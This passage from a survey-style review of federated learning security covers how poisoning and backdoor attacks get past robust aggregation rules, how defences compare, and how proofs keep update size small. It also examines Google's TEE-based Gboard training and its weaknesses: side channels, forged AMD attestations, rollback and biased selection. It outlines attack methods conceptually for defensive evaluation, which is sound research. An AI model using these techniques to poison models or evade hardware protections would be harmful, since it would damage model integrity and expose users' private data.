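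The median takes the middle value, 6. Krum accepts only the one update closest to its nearest neighbours, which here is 4, because 2 and 6 are both only 2 away. All these rules assume that most clients are honest.

Robust aggregation rules also tend to discard honest clients with unusual data, as Krum did in the edge-case tests. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their next-word model using median aggregation and no attacker, it reached 16.2% accuracy instead of 19.3%.

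Krum can help an attacker. Late in training, honest updates scatter around the current model. An attacker can send a backdoored model that lies very close to the current one, so that it has more near neighbours than any honest update. Krum then selects that model without averaging it with the others, so the attacker doesn't need to enlarge the update. Fake clients make this easier. In *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the fake clients all send the same update, so the distance between their updates is zero.

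### Staying within the spread

Attackers soon learned to send updates that a robust aggregation rule would accept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their backdoored model with a penalty for deviating from what is normal. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tailored untargeted attacks to particular rules. In each round, their attacker works out which direction the model would move without an attack and pushes it as far as possible in the opposite direction.

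How far the attacker can shift the aggregate depends on how much the honest clients' values differ. The table shows two cohorts with the same honest mean, 5. In both, the attacker sends a value just below the lowest honest one, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values.

| Honest updates | Attacker sends | Values the server averages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 6 | 3 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.7 |
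| −10, −2, 8, 24 | −11 | −10, −2, 8 | −1.3 |

The attacker barely slows the model down in the first cohort but moves it backwards in the second, even though −11 hardly stands out beside −10. The server discarded the attacker's value in both cases, but it also had to discard the highest honest value. A real attacker can do this at every weight in every round.

Fang and colleagues raised the error rate of a digit-recognition model trained with Krum from 11% to 75%. The strongest version of their attack assumes the attacker knows every honest client's data, and they describe this version as an upper limit rather than a realistic case. They also tried a defence that tests updates on data held by the server and removes those that increase the loss most. It worked against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum.

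In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) made such attacks stronger and less dependent on the rule. Their attacker starts from an estimate of the honest average and moves away from it in a harmful direction, stopping just before the server would reject the update. An attacker that doesn't know the rule can instead keep its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. With honest updates of 2, 4, 6 and 9, that limit allows any value from 2 to 9. Across millions of weights, the same limit leaves much more room to do harm.

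On small photographs, the new attacks reduced accuracy by about 45 percentage points, even when the attacker couldn't see the honest updates. In the same test, Fang's attack reduced it by 11.8 points and another earlier attack by 30.0.

Their own defence, DnC, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it. The reasoning is that an update can do serious damage only by deviating noticeably in some direction. An attack they designed specifically against DnC reduced accuracy on the photographs by only 6.1 points. This is a stronger test than most defences get, but the photographs were evenly distributed among the clients. On handwriting from people with different styles, DnC was clearly better than older rules only when the attacker couldn't see the honest updates.

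### How the defences perform now

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on similar and dissimilar client data. The table gives the digit model's accuracy under FedSGD, averaged over their model-poisoning attacks. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 97% with similar data and 94% with dissimilar data.

| Rule | Similar data | Dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% | 47% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% |
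| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% |
| Median | 92% | 52% |
| Norm-bounding | 83% | 62% |
| DnC | 95% | 66% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% |

Krum and the trimmed mean, two of the best-known defences, were hardly better than no defence when clients' data were similar, and slightly worse than no defence when the data were dissimilar. *GuardFed* (2025) explains that dissimilar data cause trouble because these rules treat an update as suspicious if it differs from the others, which makes sense only if honest updates are alike. Federated learning is most useful when clients' data differ, so the right-hand column matters more.

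Only FLTrust held up well there. Its server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and uses the resulting update as a reference. It ignores any client whose update points away from the reference, gives more weight to those that point the same way, and rescales all updates to the reference's length, so a client gains nothing by enlarging its update. But the server needs data resembling the clients' data, and many operators use federated learning because they have no such data.

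In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 published defences and found that their tests were often too easy. About 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels, about half used evenly distributed data, and around 30% used only a dataset of handwritten digits, which is hard to attack. In the reviewers' own tests on pictures of clothing, with data distributed very unevenly across clients, the trimmed mean gave 86% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell to 59% under Fang's attack and 51% under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's.

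They also defeated FLDetector, a more elaborate defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and excludes clients that deviate too far. Their attacker sends the predicted update plus a harmful change about as large as the usual prediction error. FLDetector then caught no malicious clients on a dataset of handwritten characters from different writers, though the attack was not as successful on every dataset.

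As in the last section, an untargeted attack on a large population needs many compromised devices. Khan and colleagues simulated about 300,000 users of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, with 50 selected per round. Fang's attack did serious damage when 20% of users were compromised, which would mean about 60,000 devices. Below 2%, it had no effect, even when the server took a plain average of the updates. These results don't cover a backdoor planted by model replacement, which needs only one selected client if nothing limits that client's update.

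### Hiding updates or checking them

Most of these defences require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Even if the server detected a suspicious jump in the total, it couldn't identify the client responsible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore argue that secure aggregation makes their attack easier.

Krum and the median don't work with secure aggregation, because a server can't sort or compare masked values. Krum also creates a privacy problem, because it adopts one client's update and everyone then receives that client's model.

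The noise that clients add for differential privacy creates a similar conflict, because it makes honest updates more irregular and an attacker can pass off harmful changes as noise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested attacks designed to satisfy both the privacy protocol and a robust aggregation rule. The attacks either kept the model from converging or significantly reduced its accuracy.

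In 2020 Blanco-Justicia and colleagues called protecting both the model and the clients' privacy an open problem. A limit on update size is easier to enforce without compromising privacy than other checks are, because a client can prove that its update is within the limit without involving anyone else's update.

### Proving that an update is small

Such a proof starts with a commitment, which hides a value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add up the commitments without learning the individual values and check that they match the sum it received. Each client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden values are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them. With a limit of 10, B and C could prove that their values of 4 and 9 are acceptable, but A could not produce a valid proof for 77.

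Two kinds of limit are common. One caps each value in the update, and the other caps the update's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The update (3, 4), for example, has a largest value of 4 and a length of 5.

In tests reported in *RoFL* (2021), a client sending an update with 262,000 values had to upload 51 megabytes to prove that every value was within a cap, or 75 megabytes to prove that the update's length was. These uploads were 48 and 72 times as large as without protection. The server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client to check the proofs and add the commitments. For a cohort of 1,000, that would take more than five hours of computing, though the work could be spread over many machines. The photograph model from 2018 had about ten times as many weights, and current language models have billions. The method seems practical for a few hospitals with a small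 model, but not for phones training a large one.

Newer designs try to make the proofs more efficient or to prove more. Ma and colleagues have each client prove both kinds of limit and also that it encrypted its update correctly. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) ties its proofs directly to the encrypted updates, which is meant to reduce traffic and checking time. A proof of size alone would let through a backdoor that fits within the limit, but this scheme can also prove that a hidden update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. This applies part of FLTrust's check to updates the server can't see, though someone still has to supply a trustworthy reference.

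*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients scale their updates to a standard length and prove that they have done so. To detect clients that submit more than once, the paper suggests a kind of group signature that shows when two submissions came from the same member without showing which member. Ordinary signatures would also expose duplicates, but they would reveal who took part in each round. The group signature stops a registered client from submitting extra updates, but an attacker who registers several clients can still submit one update from each.

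## Google's keyboard system: moving training into protected hardware

Most of the attacks so far depend on a setup in which phones compute updates and a server that outsiders cannot inspect combines them. Google has changed this setup for Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026, phones upload encrypted training data, and all training takes place in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on servers. Google still operates the system, but the design is meant to keep Google from seeing the data and to let outsiders check what happens to the data.

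### The system it replaces

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes a system like those covered so far, in which phones computed gradients and secure aggregation limited what the server could learn from them. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports that more than 30 Gboard language models had formal privacy guarantees, with epsilon values between 0.994 and 13.69.

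Strong guarantees of this kind required trust in the server. Gboard's training method correlates its noise across rounds. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains that such methods are hard to spread across phones because they have to keep track of earlier rounds. The server added the noise instead, and phone owners could not check that it did so correctly.

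The old design was also awkward to run. A phone had to stay available long enough to finish its share of the training, and the model had to be small enough for a phone to compute its gradients.

### Protected hardware and published programs

The TEEs in the new system are virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts, so the computer's operator sees only ciphertext. Google uses two versions of this technology, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. On request, the hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report with a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine is running. The chip maker certifies the signing key, so anyone who trusts the chip maker can check remotely what software is running.

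A fingerprint is useful only if people know which program it belongs to. Google publishes the source code so that anyone can rebuild the program and check that the fingerprints match. It also records approved programs in a transparency log, a public register that outsiders can monitor. Phones reject any program that isn't in the log, so Google can't secretly apply special rules to one phone.

Training a model then works as follows:

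1. Google publishes an access policy, which contains the full training program, written in Python, and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy are both in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
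4. When a training run starts, a TEE proves through attestation that it is running the permitted software. Only then does the key service release the decryption keys.
5. The TEE decrypts the data and trains the model, sharing the work with other TEEs after checking their attestations. It adds noise and releases only the protected model.

The policy can also set a privacy limit. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the program stops with an error if the total privacy loss would exceed 0.58 zCDP.

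*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes the key service, which Google first built for collecting statistics. Several TEEs hold the keys in memory together with a record of how programs have used the data. Google can't erase this record by restarting the service, because that would destroy the keys too. The keys also expire, after which nobody can decrypt the uploads, but outsiders can't verify that the keys expire on time.

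Eichner and colleagues concede that a published policy may fail to protect users if it is mistaken or malicious, and they rely on users or auditors to notice. The phone's checks presumably run in software that Google supplies, so an auditor would have to inspect the app as well as the server programs.

### The data now leave the phone

The new system would hardly count as federated learning under the original definition, since phones hand over their training data, though encrypted. Google revised the definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which dropped the requirement that phones and server divide the work in a particular way. Under the new definition, several clients solve a machine-learning problem together under a service provider's coordination. A complete system should let clients "maintain full control over their data", over which programs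 may use the data, and over how those programs anonymise the results. Brendan McMahan, who helped coin the term "federated learning", co-wrote the paper.

"Full control" seems overstated, because Google writes the policies for its own keyboard. Phones can still refuse to upload under an unpublished policy, and owners can opt out.

Using TEEs doesn't require data to leave the device. Meta's Papaya system computes gradients on phones and uses TEEs only to combine them. *Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for farms, in which the raw data stay on computers at the farm and a TEE in the cloud aggregates the model weights. The TEE added less than 2% to the total training time. If the TEE in such a system fails, an attacker still has to reconstruct the data from the updates, whereas a failure of Google's TEEs exposes the training data directly.

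### More phones and less noise

In return, Google can train on more phones and decide exactly when to use each upload. The table shows three comparisons from Daly and colleagues. Noise is given relative to the clipping limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese model, 3,000 rounds, cohorts of 6,500** | | |
| Contributions | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices | 17.8 million uploads |
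| Time to collect them | 38 days, during training | About 6 days, before training |
| **English model, 5,000 rounds, cohorts of 6,500** | | |
| Most rounds in which one device took part | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two appearances | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for a budget of 0.232 zCDP | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| **English model in a live test** | | |
| Privacy budget | 0.641 zCDP | 0.215 zCDP |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

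In the Japanese case, 20.5 million of the available phones never received a task under the old system. Another 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Under the new system, phones rarely fail because preparing an upload takes far less work than computing a gradient. Most of the available phones that didn't upload had no suitable data.

Training for 3,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500 requires 19.5 million contributions. The old system drew these from 8.5 million phones, so each phone took part 2.3 times on average. The new system needs to use each upload only about 1.1 times.

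Using each phone less often reduces the noise needed to protect it. The 11.8 million uploads for the English model were enough for about 1,800 different cohorts, so the program could use each one once before reusing any. Under the old system, phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be picked again.

In the live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new system's best model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed Gboard's suggestions, using a third of the privacy budget. That corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.7 instead of 8.3, assuming the standard conversion and the delta of one in ten billion used in Gboard's earlier guarantees. One device's data can then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 100, rather than about 4,000. The new model's epsilon falls between 10, which Google Research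 calls reasonable, and 1, which it calls strong.

The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Moving training off the phones should allow much larger models, but Daly and colleagues expect that these may need graphics processors inside the TEEs.

### What happens to the earlier attacks

The new design removes several of the powers described in earlier sections because phones no longer train anything. Google's papers do not discuss each power individually, so the table separates what they state from what follows from the design. In the table, "Closed" assumes that the TEEs work as intended and that the published program applies differential privacy correctly.

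| Exploitable point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the model sent to clients | Closed | Inferred |
| Choosing who takes part | Narrowed | Partly stated by Google |
| Reading individual updates | Closed | Stated by Google |
| Fake participants who withhold noise | Closed | Inferred; Google states that the privacy guarantee withstands fake users |
| Enlarging an update | Closed | Inferred |
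| Poisoning the training data | Open | Inferred |

Phones no longer receive weights to train on, so a server can't send them crafted or inconsistent ones. The operator can still load unpublished settings, possibly including a crafted starting model, into a published program. But the program limits each contribution and adds noise regardless of the starting weights, so the operator shouldn't learn more than differential privacy allows.

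The operator can hold back uploads or add fake ones before a run starts. Eichner and colleagues therefore require that the privacy guarantee hold for a phone even if every other participant is fake. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. Hiding this selection would give a smaller privacy budget for the same noise, because the operator would be uncertain about who took part. To hide it, Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably or having the program request more uploads than it uses.

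**Individual updates.** Gradients now exist only inside the TEEs. The operator sees encrypted uploads going in and protected results coming out.

**Withheld noise.** The TEE adds all the noise by itself, so fake clients have no share to leave out.

**Enlarged updates.** An attacker who controls a phone's software can choose what data to upload, but can't send a finished update. The TEE computes and clips the update, so the attacker can't replace the model by multiplying an update.

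**Poisoned data.** Daly and colleagues describe no check on whether uploaded text is genuine, and Google can't look for suspicious uploads itself because they are encrypted. A published program could filter them inside the TEE. Clipping limits the influence of any one upload, but an attacker with many phones can upload the same poisoned data from each. An attacker's phone no longer has to wait for the server to select it, but this gives the attacker little advantage overall because honest phones don't have to wait either.

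A curious client loses its view of the training as well, because phones no longer need a new model every round.

### Watching a TEE from outside

The new system has its own weaknesses. An operator can't read a TEE's memory directly but can observe how the TEE uses it. Such indirect leaks are called side channels.

The operator's software still manages memory in pages of 4 kilobytes. By temporarily withdrawing a page, the operator can see when the program next needs it. Shared caches, which hold recently used data, reveal which 64-byte blocks the program accesses. The AMD chips in the study below always encrypt the same content at the same address to the same ciphertext, so the operator can tell when a value changes. AMD, Intel and ARM exclude page and cache leaks from the protections they promise for their TEEs, which leaves application developers to prevent them.

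*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) tested these side channels on code that Google had deployed for Gboard. The code, described in Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, finds words that many people type but the keyboard doesn't know yet. It counts the words, adds noise to the counts and publishes only the common words.

The researchers used web addresses instead of words in their demonstration. To learn whether a person visited site X or site Y, an attacker adds 99 fake reports of X to the person's real report. The program's table then has one entry if the person visited X and two if they visited Y, and the second entry makes the program repeat its noise-adding step once more. In a simplified version of the code, a basic classifier trained on memory traces told the two cases apart every time. Google's own code showed the same kind of leak.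 The noise in the published result didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker used the memory traces instead of the result.

As a defence, the researchers added a random number of dummy entries to the table, about 200 on average at a strict setting. This hid how often the program repeated the step, but the attacker could still tell X from Y by looking at which memory pages the program used while counting.

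In a harder test, the attacker always determined correctly whether an address was on a list of 301 addresses that might reveal someone's language or location. It then had to identify the address, and the side channels closed 44% of the gap between the best guess without them and certainty.

These experiments did not cover model training. But a language model usually looks up a row of its embedding table for each word, so its memory accesses depend on the text. If a row consists of 128 numbers of four bytes each, a page holds eight rows, and an observer who sees which page the program reads could narrow the word down to eight candidates. A training program would have to disguise these accesses to prevent this.

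Tracing is also slow. In one test, it stretched a 0.46-millisecond run to 0.56 seconds, a slowdown of about 1,200 times. At that rate, tracing a whole three-week training run would take about 70 years. But an attacker interested in one person would need to trace only the moments when the program handles that person's upload, and the operator can see which uploads each round uses.

Switching to Intel's chips would not clearly solve the side-channel problem. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) study side channels on Intel's TDX and note that developers lack practical tools even to measure the leakage. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that Google's key service doesn't prevent side channels and describe addressing them as an ongoing research and engineering effort.

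### Forged attestations and physical access

The key service releases keys to any TEE with a valid attestation that matches the policy. An operator who could forge such an attestation could therefore obtain the keys and decrypt the uploads outside a TEE.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that this is possible on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. These chips sign attestations with a key derived from a secret seed and the firmware version. AMD applies a one-way function to the seed repeatedly, more times for older versions, so someone who breaks into old firmware can't calculate the keys for newer versions, but anyone with the seed can calculate the keys for every version.

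The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They could then extract the seed because AMD had protected the hardware fuses that store such secrets against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, they could forge attestations for any firmware version. The attack requires no physical tampering, but it does require full control over the computer and its firmware, which a data centre operator has.

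Google's policies set a minimum firmware version, but a forged attestation can list a newer version than the chip runs. Daly and colleagues don't say which generation of AMD chips Google uses, but the attack would threaten the keyboard system if the key service accepts attestations from Milan chips.

An operator can also attack the hardware physically. For example, a precisely timed voltage disturbance can make the security processor skip a signature check and load malicious firmware. Eichner and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their threat model because they demand great skill and have no known mitigation. The first reason is not very reassuring when the suspected attacker is a company the size of Google, which has skilled engineers and runs its own data centres. Eichner and colleagues also say that the first version is not fully robust against a malicious data centre operator if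 the TEEs have such vulnerabilities.

The promise that Google can't read the data therefore holds only if Google doesn't attack the hardware. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker doesn't collude with the operator. The new system still makes abuse considerably harder. An insider who wanted to read uploads would have to break into a TEE or get a malicious program past the public log, whereas altering an ordinary server program might leave no public trace.

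### Repeated runs and missing uploads

A TEE protects a program while it runs, but the operator can still choose what data reach it and restart it from an old saved state. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how these weaknesses, called input manipulation and state rollback, undermine other federated systems based on TEEs.

Together they allow an exact comparison between a round that includes the target and one that doesn't. The operator lets a TEE aggregate a round, returns it to its earlier state, and has it aggregate the same updates again without the target's. The TEE works correctly both times. Adding fresh noise in each run wouldn't prevent the attack, because the operator could repeat both runs many times and average the noise away.

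Google's system guards against releasing the same result more than once with different noise. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can release a result only if the key service updates its record in the same step, and the operator can't roll that record back. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

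Wu and colleagues examined several published designs on paper, including Google's 2024 design. They rated Google's as protected against repeated aggregation, unlike Papaya and three others, but open to biased client selection. Their assessment predates the keyboard paper, but Google has kept the same kind of key service, and the newer paper doesn't appear to describe any mechanism that forces the operator to include every upload.

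Biased client selection can seriously damage a model. In the researchers' simulation, a server excluded clients with pictures of trucks, and the resulting model recognised only 12.5% of trucks. With their defence, it recognised 84%. For Gboard, this looks more like a risk to the keyboard's quality than to privacy. Google could leave out a particular group's typing, but it has little reason to make its own product worse.

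*DIST-FL* spreads the work over several servers with TEEs, most of which must be honest. The leading server can't start aggregating until more than half of the servers have confirmed which updates they received and sent it any it was missing. Training took about twice as long as with a single TEE. Google would probably gain little from this unless other organisations ran some of the servers, because a dishonest operator would otherwise control all of them.

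### Cryptography as a second layer

Google researchers Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect new side channels to appear in TEEs, and argue in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that a system should protect data even when a TEE fails. Their design encrypts each phone's contribution so that a server can add the contributions without decrypting them. Individual data stay encrypted even inside the TEE, and the system decrypts only the total, with noise included. Google is introducing this design for statistics on Android's safety features.

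The keyboard system can't simply adopt this method, which adds up numbers, because it has to train on the text itself. When phones computed the gradients, the server needed only their sum, which cryptography can protect. Now that Google has moved the rest of the training off the phones, the privacy of the text depends on the TEEs alone. Eichner and colleagues call combining TEEs with cryptography an important direction for future work.

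### Outside scrutiny

Daly and colleagues explain what outsiders can audit but don't report that anyone has done so. The two side-channel studies come closest to an outside test of Google's TEE-based code, but Google employees co-wrote both. Shen and Qin tested AMD's chips, and Wu and colleagues assessed a published design, so neither study examined the running keyboard system.

An auditor could rebuild the programs from source, compare their fingerprints with the log and check that the training program adds enough noise. To assess side channels, the auditor would also have to run the training program on the same kind of hardware and measure what its memory accesses reveal about the text.
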